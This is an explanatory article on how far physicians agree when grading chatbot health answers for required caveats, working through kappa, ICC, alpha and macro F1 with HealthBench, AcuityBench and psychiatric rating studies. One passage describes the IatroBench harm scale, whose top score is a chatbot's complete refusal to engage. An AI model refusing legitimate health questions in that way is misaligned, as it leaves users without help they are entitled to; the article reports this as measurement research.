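# How far physicians and other experts agree on which caveats a good answer must include

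## What experts are asked to agree on, and how agreement is measured

Many people now take health questions to chatbots built on large language models, and researchers test the answers by having clinicians grade them. The clinicians often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for what an answer should or should not contain, and mark each criterion as met or not met. Some criteria concern facts, and others concern caveats, which are the warnings, limits, conditions and instructions to seek help that qualify an answer. An answer that omits a listed caveat loses points for incompleteness. Deducting those points makes sense only if qualified experts would agree that the caveat belonged in the answer. Published figures on how often they agree are easy to misread.

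In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five public chatbots 22 questions, including how to tell whether leg symptoms come from poor blood flow. A reasonable answer to a patient who asks this describes cramp that comes on with walking and fades with rest. A candidate warning is that anyone whose leg suddenly becomes painful, cold, pale or numb should go to an emergency department at once, because the blood supply may have failed.

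An expert can judge three things about that warning. The first is requirement, or whether a good answer to this question needs the warning. Experts can decide that before any answer exists. One surgeon might insist on the warning because a sudden loss of blood flow can lead to amputation. Another might reply that the patient asked how to recognise a condition, and that emergency instructions belong in the answer to a different question. The second is presence, or whether a particular answer contains the warning. This also takes judgment, because graders have to decide whether "see a doctor promptly if things get worse" counts. The third is harm, or how badly the patient could fare if the warning is missing, which depends on how likely the emergency is and whether the patient would have gone to hospital anyway.

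Two doctors can agree that an answer lacks the warning but disagree about whether that is a fault, or agree that it is a fault but disagree about how much it matters.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for omissions in machine-written hospital summaries, treating requirement and presence as separate steps. The program estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the patient's notes, then checks whether the summary covers those most likely to be included. Clinicians made versions of both judgements for the study. Two internists labelled 300 sentences by whether a hospital summary reflected them, and reached a weighted kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A pair of board-certified clinicians judged whether flagged items were clinically meaningful omissions, and reached a kappa of 0.43 for 250 items from OmitEHR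 and 0.18 for 250 items from a rival program. Presence looks like the easier judgement on these numbers, but the comparison is rough because the 0.65 comes from a three-step scale that gives partial credit for near misses.

Experts may find it even harder to agree on harm. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) had five specialists rate 50 chatbot answers about bone stress injuries, the overuse damage common in runners. Their agreement, measured by a chance-corrected coefficient called Gwet's AC2, was 0.84 for accuracy, 0.72 for comprehensiveness and only 0.29 for harm. The rating form may have contributed, because 5 meant "excellent" on every scale, including the one headed "harm", and a rater could easily read that scale in reverse. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, got a better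 result with a scale that spelled out its steps, from 0 for an answer that leaves the user a workable way forward to 4 for a complete refusal to engage. Two physicians who scored the harm of omissions in 100 answers gave identical scores 69% of the time and came within one point 98% of the time, for a weighted kappa of 0.578. Even so, Gringras regards judging severity as more subjective than checking what an answer covers.

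Many studies combine several judgements in one rating. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) collects the definitions of completeness used for medical chatbots. One counts an answer as thorough if it addresses every question the patient asked. Another gives the top mark to answers with information beyond what the grader expected. A third defines an omission as important information whose absence could cause clinical harm, so the grader has to decide all at once whether the information was required, whether it is missing, and whether its absence could cause harm. If two graders using this definition disagree, their marks don't show which of these points they disagreed on.

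Rubric studies mostly measure whether answers meet criteria written in advance, so their agreement figures are weak evidence of how far doctors agree on what an answer must contain. In OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, graders marked criteria as met or not met without saying whether each one was necessary. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) repeats the explanation that graders disagree because physicians have diverging views of what makes a good response, which may be partly right. But a physician who thinks a warning is pointless can still mark it "met", so high agreement on presence can hide a dispute about whether the warning is required. Two physicians who both think the warning is vital can also disagree over whether a vague sentence satisfies the criterion, so low agreement can result from loose wording alone. The long-running RAND/UCLA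 panels, in which experts rate whether care is necessary, come closer to measuring agreement on requirements directly.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of judgements on which two raters gave the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters who say yes to nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if they never read the items. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the raters' overall yes and no rates would produce by luck:

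kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical example, two clinicians each label 100 candidate warnings "required" or "not required". They agree on "required" for 80 and "not required" for 5, so raw agreement is 85%. Of the other 15, the first clinician alone labels 8 "required" and the second alone labels 7, which brings their "required" totals to 88 and 87. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would be expected to agree on "required" for 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 of the warnings and on "not required" for 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156, so chance agreement is 0.7812. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

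On a different list, both clinicians might say "required" for 43 warnings and "not required" for 42, with the same 8 and 7 in dispute. Raw agreement is still 85%, but each clinician now says "required" about half the time, so chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa is 0.70.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing starting from real data. Two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs and disagreed on 7, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the agreements were "yes". When Kowalska and colleagues changed the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the 7 disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

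Both values are correct. On the list with 80 shared "required" verdicts, the first clinician called 88 warnings required, and the second agreed about 80 of them, or 91%, so a second clinician would usually confirm a recorded omission. The clinicians agreed much less often about which warnings an answer may leave out. The first named 12, and the second agreed about 5. Kappa is low on this list because the clinicians agree on so few of these exceptions.

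Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no" separately, alongside kappa. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared "yes" verdicts, divided by the total number of "yes" verdicts from both raters. Negative agreement is the same calculation for "no" verdicts. For the dogs' left eyes, positive agreement was 94% and negative agreement was 22%. For the clinicians who shared 80 "yes" verdicts and 5 "no" verdicts, the figures are 91% and 40%.

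Kappa also depends on how the list of caveats was drawn up. Suppose the researchers add 75 warnings to the first list that no doctor would want in the answer, and both clinicians reject them all. Raw agreement rises to 91% and kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.83, although the clinicians still disagree about the same 15 warnings. A study that draws its candidates from what clinicians have already proposed will therefore tend to show lower agreement than one that also includes warnings clinicians would obviously reject.

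For the hospital summaries in *OmitEHR*, raw agreement between the two clinicians was 72.0% on the items from OmitEHR and 73.6% on those from the rival program, even though kappa was much lower for the rival. This happened because both clinicians rejected 167 of the rival's 250 items and both confirmed only 17. Lin and colleagues counted an omission as confirmed if either clinician accepted it, which gives 141 for OmitEHR. Requiring both clinicians to accept it would have given 71.

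### Agreement among more raters, or on longer scales

For ordered scales such as 0 to 4, researchers use weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily than smaller ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

For total scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variation in scores into a part from real differences between the answers, a part from some raters being harsher than others, and a remainder. The ICC is the answers' share of the total. If the three parts are 6, 1 and 3, the ICC for absolute agreement is 6/10, or 0.60. A "consistency" version ignores harshness and gives 6/9, or 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a consistency value above the absolute one as a sign that the raters differ systematically. Much like kappa, the ICC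 falls when the answers barely differ in quality. If the answers' part drops from 6 to 1, the absolute ICC drops to 0.20, even though the raters are as careful as before.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, and the number may vary from item to item. For yes/no labels, *RedactionBench* (2026) gives the formula as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters, the observed disagreement is the share of items on which they split. The expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. The two clinicians who agreed that 80 items were "required" and 5 were "not required", and split on the other 15, gave 200 verdicts, of which 175 were "required" and 25 "not required". Two random draws from that pool differ 22% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.22, about 0.32. Alpha is negative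 when raters split more often than random draws would.

Macro F1 comes from machine learning, where it measures how well one set of labels matches another. Take one rater's labels as the reference. For the label "met", precision is the share of the other rater's "met" verdicts that the reference confirms, and recall is the share of the reference's "met" verdicts that the other rater also gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

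F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, uses macro F1 to compare an AI grader with HealthBench's physicians. For two raters and two labels, the two F1 values equal positive and negative agreement, so the clinicians who agreed on 80 "met" and 5 "not met" labels have a macro F1 of (0.914 + 0.400) / 2, or 0.66.

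*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that chance alone can yield a macro F1 of up to 0.5 when there are two labels, so a score of 0.66 is much less impressive than it looks. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that two different formulas share the name, and their results can differ by as much as 0.5.

Here are the two lists of 100 warnings side by side, with 15 disputed warnings on each:

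| Measure | Shared verdicts: 80 required, 5 not | Shared verdicts: 43 required, 42 not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Positive agreement | 91% | 85% |
| Negative agreement | 40% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Macro F1 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

### 98.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.491

The study that supplied the question about leg symptoms is an extreme case. Zhong and colleagues collected 110 first answers from the five chatbots on May 28 and 29, 2026, covering artery disease, aneurysms, blood thinners and anaesthesia. Two vascular surgeons, each with more than ten years of practice, scored the answers independently without knowing which chatbot had written them. For agreement with guidelines, they gave 0 to misleading content, 1 to content that partly agreed but was incomplete, and 2 to content that agreed and was suitably qualified.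 They also rated potential clinical risk from 0 to 2.

The surgeons gave the same score to 108 of the 110 answers (98.2%) on each scale. Weighted kappa was 0.491 on both scales, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 1.

After a senior surgeon had settled the disagreements, 107 of the 110 answers scored 2, the top mark, for guideline concordance, and 3 scored 1. The published figures fit a pattern in which both surgeons marked down one answer, each marked down one more that the other had passed, and both passed the remaining 107. That pattern gives a kappa of 0.491. If one surgeon had changed a single verdict so that both marked down one of the disputed answers, kappa would have been 0.80. If instead one surgeon had passed the answer that both marked down, kappa would have been about −0.01. Because kappa depends on only three of the 110 answers, the interval was bound to cover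 nearly the whole range from chance to perfect agreement.

An anaesthesiologist then scored the 25 answers on heart risk, blood thinners and anaesthesia without seeing the earlier marks, and matched the settled scores on 24 of them (96.0%). This agreement was lower than the surgeons' 98.2%, but kappa was higher, at 0.648. Its interval again ran from 0 to 1.

The same surgeons look far more reliable on scales where the answers varied. For DISCERN, a standard questionnaire on the quality of health information, the ICC was 0.940. The JAMA benchmark criteria concern whether a text shows its author, sources, date and disclosures, and checking for a named author is almost purely a judgement of presence. On these criteria, exact agreement was only 89.1%, but weighted kappa was 0.898.

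The surgeons' 98.2% is also limited evidence about required caveats because the investigators had written down in advance what a guideline-concordant answer to each question should look like, and the surgeons had practised on example cases that included medication caveats and incomplete emergency guidance. Any disagreement over which caveats were required had therefore largely been settled before scoring began. The data also can't separate whether a caveat was missing from whether its absence was harmful, because the three answers that lost a mark for concordance were the same three that received a risk flag. All three lacked qualifiers. One gave intervals for monitoring an aneurysm without enough emphasis on the patient's own circumstances; one gave rules for stopping blood thinners without enough about kidney function and bleeding risk; one discussed surgery on the neck arteries without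 properly distinguishing patients by symptoms and degree of narrowing. Zhong and colleagues say that the scores were too crowded at the top of the scale to support conclusions about clinical sufficiency or safety.

Kappa can be close to zero, or undefined, even when agreement is very high. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 record extracts. One item had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027. Several others had 100% agreement and no kappa, because the formula divides zero by zero when every verdict is the same.

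### Where the labels come from

Papers usually translate these coefficients into words, and readers tend to remember the words. Zhong and colleagues call their 0.491 "moderate", which is its label on the Landis and Koch scale. Most medical papers use this scale, which runs from "slight" below 0.20 through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" above 0.80. The same value is "weak" on a stricter scale by McHugh. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* reports its results on both scales. According to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, Landis and Koch's own article describes their divisions as arbitrary.

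Guidelines for interpreting the ICC also differ. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows Koo and Li's guideline, under which an ICC of 0.45 is "poor" because "moderate" begins at 0.5. *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* uses a guideline under which the same value is "fair or good" because "poor" stops at 0.40.

None of these cut-offs is adjusted for how unevenly the verdicts were split, or for what happens to a patient when the raters are wrong. The two clinicians disagreed about 15 of the 100 warnings on each list, but on Landis and Koch's scale their agreement is "fair" for one list and "substantial" for the other.

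## HealthBench: physicians grading the same answer against the same criterion

The two vascular surgeons' kappa depended on three answers out of 110. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives a much more stable estimate because it draws on 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. When two physicians graded the same answer against the same criterion, they gave different verdicts a little over a fifth of the time, though it is harder to tell what they disagreed about.

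### What the physicians graded

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that a chatbot has to answer. It has more than 48,000 criteria, and 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public re-implementation. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals and context seeking, which means noticing that the user has left out something important and asking for it.

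Each criterion adds or deducts points. *Does the Citation Matter?* quotes one that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. Physicians wrote most of the criteria, including these two, each for one particular conversation.

Researchers measure agreement using verdicts on a different and much smaller set of 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. Inspect Evals describes these as critical behaviours with strong physician agreement, so any disagreement in the verdicts arose after physicians had largely agreed on what to look for. Borgohain and Mariathas count 29,511 cases, where a case is one conversation, one chatbot answer and one criterion. Of the physicians, 186 acted as graders. Exactly two of them gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases, and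 no case had more than five graders.

These general criteria account for only a small part of most scores. *Does the Citation Matter?* graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written health summaries on HealthBench, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria that applied were specific to one conversation. The summaries earned 84.2% of the available points on the general criteria but only 21.6% of the points for completeness. Most of the missing caveats that lower an answer's score are therefore probably in the specific criteria, which the 60,896 verdicts don't cover.

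### How often two physicians agree

Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They split most often on the themes of context seeking (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), where the right answer is often largely a caveat, such as a question about a missing detail or an instruction to go to hospital. They split least often on hedging (19.2%), but caveats also matter in that theme, which covers answering when the facts or the evidence are uncertain.

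Borgohain and Mariathas don't give a kappa, but their averages are enough to work out a rough one. Physicians marked 77.0% of criteria "met", and two graders picked at random from the same case disagreed 22.0% of the time. (This is slightly below 22.5% because a case with four or five graders counts as split even if only one dissents.) Two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time, so:

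kappa ≈ 1 − 0.220 / 0.354 ≈ 0.38

The same averages show how the pairs of verdicts must have been distributed:

| Two verdicts on the same case | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both "met" | 66% |
| One "met", one "not met" | 22% |
| Both "not met" | 12% |

A second physician agrees with a "met" verdict about 86% of the time, but with a "not met" verdict only about 52% of the time. If a criterion asks for a warning, "not met" means the first physician judged the warning to be missing, and a second would agree only about half the time.

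Averaging 0.86 and 0.52 gives a macro F1 of about 0.69, which fits the measured values. Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro F1 between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73 across the themes. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* re-checked a random sample of 3,000 cases with 6,200 physician verdicts and found a macro F1 of 0.681 between physicians.

The re-check was meant to validate GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that usually grades HealthBench answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, slightly better than they did against one another and almost the same as the 0.709 OpenAI had reported. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 0.709 to physician disagreement, which mechanically limits the score any grader can reach.

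Disagreement between physicians limits how well any grader can score, but GPT-4.1 is well below that limit. When two physicians split, any verdict matches exactly one of them. A grader that was right whenever the physicians agreed would therefore match 89% of individual verdicts, and its macro F1 would be between 0.81 and 0.87, depending on how it marked the split cases. GPT-4.1 scores 0.707, so it must also be wrong on a fair number of cases where both physicians agree. The comparison with physicians shows that GPT-4.1 matches a physician's verdicts about as well as another physician does, which isn't a high standard when kappa is 0.38.

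A smaller study suggests that agreement may be better on whole rubrics, which mix general criteria with ones written for the conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, replacing details such as foreign emergency numbers and drugs. Two physicians graded one chatbot answer per consultation against a rubric of about 13 criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both had graded, slightly less than the 78% in the original data. Kappa was still higher, at 0.51, because "met" and "not met" were about equally common. Macro F1 was also higher, at 0.756. The graders had the advantage of reviewing the wording of each criterion in the same sitting.

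That review asked physicians to judge the criteria rather than the answer. Both reviewers approved 955 of 1,020 criteria, and Hisada and colleagues put raw agreement at 93.7%, so both reviewers can have raised the same objection to only about one criterion. On the other 64 or so, one reviewer objected and the other either didn't or wanted a different remedy. Kappa for "approve" against "object" could be as low as zero. Most of the objections concerned structure, wording, accuracy or points, so this isn't direct evidence about which warnings are required. But it suggests that physicians can approve nearly all of a list and still disagree about what to change in it.

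### Where the variation in verdicts comes from

The main analysis by Borgohain and Mariathas asks why some verdicts are "met" and others "not met". They coded the verdicts as 1 and 0 and fitted a linear mixed model, which treats each verdict as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's adjustment + criterion's adjustment + residual

The physician's adjustment is positive for lenient graders and negative for harsh ones. The criterion's adjustment is positive for criteria that answers usually meet. The residual is whatever remains. The model then estimates how much of the total variance comes from each part:

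| Part | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for very little of the variance. Their variance of 0.0043 means that a grader one standard deviation more lenient than average marks "met" only about 7 percentage points more often. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh physicians are not the cause of the splits.

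They interpret the residual as two kinds of noise, using terms from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Pattern noise is a physician's individual reaction to a particular case. Occasion noise is the difference between a physician's verdict today and the one they would give next week. No physician in the data graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two.

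But the residual also contains real differences between cases, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose one chatbot tells a patient with a suddenly cold, painful leg to go to an emergency department, and another doesn't. Two physicians both mark the first answer "met" and the second "not met". The verdicts vary even though the physicians agree perfectly. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains that variation, so it ends up in the residual.

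The disagreement rate makes it possible to separate the two. For a pair of 0/1 verdicts on one case, the variance within the case is half the probability that they differ, which is 0.220 / 2 = 0.110. The total variance is 0.1807, so about 61% of it is disagreement. The other 39% consists of differences on which the graders agree, and it nearly equals the kappa of 0.38 because for yes/no verdicts the two measure almost the same thing. If the published shares for physician and criterion are right, the full breakdown is roughly:

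| Part | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Leniency of individual physicians | 2% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | 59% |
| Criterion | 16% |
| Agreed differences between cases | 23% |

Disagreement is still the largest part, but it is closer to 60% than to 80%.

The 16% for the criterion is also uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas say that a more suitable model, with fully crossed effects, was too demanding to compute at this scale. When they added a term for how each physician handles each criterion, the criterion's share fell by half. Some of that share may therefore reflect physicians' personal readings of a criterion. One physician might always count "see your doctor" as a referral, while another never does.

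Borgohain and Mariathas also ran a second analysis that avoids the mixing by using the split itself as the outcome. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method, and they conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case. The data have too few graders per case to support that conclusion. If every case had the same 22% chance of dividing its two graders, chance alone would determine which cases ended up split, and the model would still leave almost all the variance unexplained. Two verdicts per case can't show whether physicians would reliably divide over a particular warning or happened to divide this once.

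A model using features of the text such as length and wording predicted when physicians would disagree with an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Models using a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance. These results don't show whether the cause of the disagreement is too subtle for these methods or there isn't much to predict.

#### Value-laden wording

Criteria that contain words like "appropriate" may divide physicians more than criteria that name a fact. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models label the statements within each criterion as factual, procedural or normative, where a normative statement requires a judgement about what ought to be done. An increase of one standard deviation in a criterion's normative share was associated with about 22% higher odds that physicians would split. But a statistical model with this measure and two measures of length had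 a pseudo-R² of 1.2%, so it barely improved the prediction of which cases would split.

This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. By majority vote, the AI models labelled 70.3% of the statements normative, leaving few purely factual criteria for comparison. Their individual labels also differed, with one model labelling 91% normative and another 71%. A proper test would give physicians the same answer with two versions of a criterion, one asking whether the referral was appropriate and the other whether the answer mentions an emergency department.

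#### Middling answers

Physicians agreed more about clearly good answers than about doubtful ones. Borgohain and Mariathas used the average pass rate as a stand-in for quality and found that physicians split in 1.9% of cases where it was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below 50%. Their fitted curve for disagreement peaks in the middle and falls towards both ends.

They acknowledge that much of this pattern arises because the same verdicts determine both the pass rate and the splits, so a case whose graders are divided can't have a pass rate near 100%. When they left out the case's own verdicts, the pattern remained, but the pseudo-R² fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

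*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, provides some independent support. Two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers from 23 runs of chatbot models on 250 cases. One group had 90 members, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly attending physicians. Agreement depended heavily on which model had written the answer. For the three models with the highest agreement, 5.3% to 6.5% of cases had a macro F1 below 0.6, compared with over 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The physicians and criteria were the same for every model, so an agreement figure partly depends on which answers were graded. An answer that says "seek medical advice if you are concerned" is harder to mark than one that ignores a cold, painful leg or one that sends the patient to hospital.

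### Does missing information cause the splits?

The most practical finding in the analysis concerns uncertainty. For 711 of the conversations, physicians had separately classified what kind of uncertainty was present. In some, the uncertainty was reducible, because the user had left something out or phrased it ambiguously. A user might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with "my other tablets" without naming them. In others the only uncertainty was irreducible, meaning that medical knowledge doesn't settle the question. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders split in each group:

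| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or ambiguous (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty barely changed the odds (odds ratio 1.01). In a separate set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation lacked enough context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%).

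Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that closing information gaps could reduce disagreement. For example, if the user doesn't name the other tablets, one physician may imagine a blood thinner and want a warning about bleeding, while another may imagine a vitamin. Even if their interpretation is right, the effect is modest, since the uncertainty labels have a pseudo-R² of 3.4%. The analysis also leaves open at least two other explanations.

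#### Different criteria for different conversations

The comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion was being graded. If conversations with missing information were graded on a criterion such as "asks for the missing detail", and the other conversations weren't, then the table partly compares one criterion with another. Borgohain and Mariathas don't list which criteria went with which kind of uncertainty, but there are several signs that the criteria differed.

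The three groups together have a split rate of 19.2%, exactly the rate for the hedging theme. The labels therefore almost certainly belong to that theme, so the comparison is at least within a single theme. Within the emergency theme, however, the categories clearly call for different behaviour. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthBench's guidance for conversations that may or may not be an emergency, depending on something the user hasn't said. A good answer can either set out the circumstances that would make it an emergency or ask for the missing fact. In a definite emergency, a good answer gives a clear referral instead.

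The wording of the criteria supports the same conclusion. The 34 criteria have only 30 different texts, because one text appears three times and two appear twice. The repeats would make sense if HealthBench lists a criterion separately under each category it applies to. When Borgohain and Mariathas added labels for theme, category and type of criterion to their first model, the criterion's share fell from 15.8% to 10.5%, while the residual barely changed. They conclude that the labels can't explain the residual. But if each criterion belongs to a single category, the labels only describe differences between criteria, so they could hardly have explained any of the residual.

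Differences between criteria also seem large enough to matter. If the criterion explains 3.9% of the variance in splits, as estimated for the simplest measure, then split rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across criteria. For the three rates in the table, the standard deviation is about 7 points.

Still, a single extra criterion probably couldn't account for the whole gap. Suppose physicians disagreed on it 35.3% of the time, as they did in conversations without enough context, and on everything else 13.2% of the time. For the overall rate to reach 28.0%, that criterion would have to make up two thirds of the cases with missing information. Either the criteria in that group differed more widely, or missing information had some effect of its own.

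#### Different pass rates

The other explanation is that chatbots may do worse when information is missing. Physicians rarely split over criteria that almost every answer meets, so the split rate can rise when fewer answers pass, even if grading is just as reliable. With kappa fixed at 0.38, a pass rate of 88% gives splits in 13% of cases and a pass rate of 66% gives splits in 28%, which are the split rates in the table. If the pass rate was 88% in two of the groups and 66% in the third, missing information would have had no effect on how well physicians agree.

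Borgohain and Mariathas don't report pass rates for the three groups, but a difference of that size is plausible. You and colleagues cite CARE-Bench, a test of medical triage in which chatbots asked for clarification in 33.5% of the responses where they should have. When they tried five models on part of that test, the best recognised 10 of the 37 points at which it needed more information, and the worst recognised none. The same doubt applies to the gap between context seeking and hedging, since a theme in which chatbots often fail will produce more splits.

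The grading data are public, so someone could check both explanations by calculating kappa separately for each criterion and category. If the three copies of the repeated text do belong to different kinds of uncertainty, they would be a good place to start.

The result for genuine medical uncertainty doesn't show that physicians agree about what to advise when the evidence is unclear. If the criterion asks whether the answer acknowledges the uncertainty, two physicians who would give opposite advice can both mark it "met".

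### When the grader has to decide whether the warning was needed

Some criteria leave the grader to decide what the answer must include. *Does the Citation Matter?* describes HealthBench's emergency criterion as a check on whether the answer referred the user to care with appropriate urgency. To apply a criterion worded as "refers urgently when needed", a grader must decide whether urgent care was needed before checking what the answer says.

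Suppose a man writes that his leg has been cold and aching since this morning, and the chatbot advises him to see a specialist within the week. One physician suspects a blocked artery and marks the criterion "not met". Another thinks it's a flare-up of a long-standing problem and marks it "met". They agree about what the answer says but not about whether the man needed to go to hospital, and the data show only that their marks differed.

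With a criterion like "tells the user to go to an emergency department if the leg is cold", both physicians would have to mark "not met", including the one who considers the instruction unnecessary, and the data would not show their disagreement. The looser criterion is also ambiguous, because "met" can mean either that the answer gave the warning or that it was right to leave it out.

There is good evidence that physicians disagree about the need for urgent care in these conversations. HealthBench's physicians had classified them, and You and colleagues counted the results for the 482 conversations in the emergency theme. A majority called 139 an emergency and 134 not an emergency, and said 180 depended on something the user hadn't said. The other 29 had no single majority category.

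Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, then had emergency physicians look again at the conversations in the conditional and non-emergency categories. They first dropped 76 that were not in English or contained too little clinical detail, such as one that said only that an infant had been crying for two hours. The raters rejected 8 more. For each of the remaining 230, five physicians from a panel of 20 independently chose a level of care:

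- monitor at home
- see a doctor within weeks
- see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- go to the emergency department now

They could also choose the boundary between two neighbouring levels.

Linzmayer and colleagues classed 61 of the 230 conversations (27%) as ambiguous because the five physicians disagreed so widely. A case still counted as consensus if three physicians said "emergency department now" and two said "within 24 to 48 hours". The 61 therefore exclude some conversations on which the panel was divided over whether the patient needed emergency care, which is the judgment needed to apply an emergency criterion. They also exclude the vaguest conversations, which the panel never saw.

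The new panel's consensus on another 49 conversations was "go to the emergency department now", although HealthBench's physicians had not put any of them in the emergency category. The two judgments don't always conflict, because the new panel had no "it depends" option and a physician who thinks a case might be an emergency may well send the patient in. But an answer that explained when to go to hospital without telling the user to go now could satisfy the original majority and fail the new one on those 49. All the new raters were emergency physicians from one academic department, so physicians in other fields might have sent fewer people to hospital.

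Graders can also disagree about what an answer recommends. To check their automated grader, two *AcuityBench* researchers read 132 chatbot answers and recorded which of four levels of care each one conveyed, whether or not that level was correct. One researcher found 15 answers too unclear to label, and the other found 1. They agreed on 73.3% of the 116 answers that both labelled. In emergency cases, chatbots often began with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the signs of an emergency further down, so a grader has to decide whether such a list amounts to an urgent referral.

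OpenAI's explanations for the splits in HealthBench, as quoted by Borgohain and Mariathas, include ambiguous criteria and answers, and differences in physicians' risk tolerance and perception of severity. Ambiguity leads physicians to disagree about whether a warning is present, while the other differences lead them to disagree about whether it was required. Both kinds of disagreement are probably common on emergency referrals, where physicians split 25.8% of the time, but the graders' single mark can't show how much each contributes. Separating them would take two marks per case, one for whether the user needed urgent care and one for whether the answer said so.

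## Psychiatrists and the reminder that a chatbot is not a professional

HealthBench's physicians recorded their verdicts but not their reasons. A study of mental-health answers combined ratings with interviews, and in the interviews psychiatrists disagreed about whether an answer must include a reminder that it comes from an AI and not from a professional.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

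For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and heavy drinking. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four chatbot models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message.

Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales, discussing what each point meant and comparing practice ratings. They then rated all the answers independently, without knowing which model had written them. Each answer received eight marks from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

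The table gives the single-rater ICC, which estimates how reliable one psychiatrist's marks are, along with Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average mark:

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
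| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

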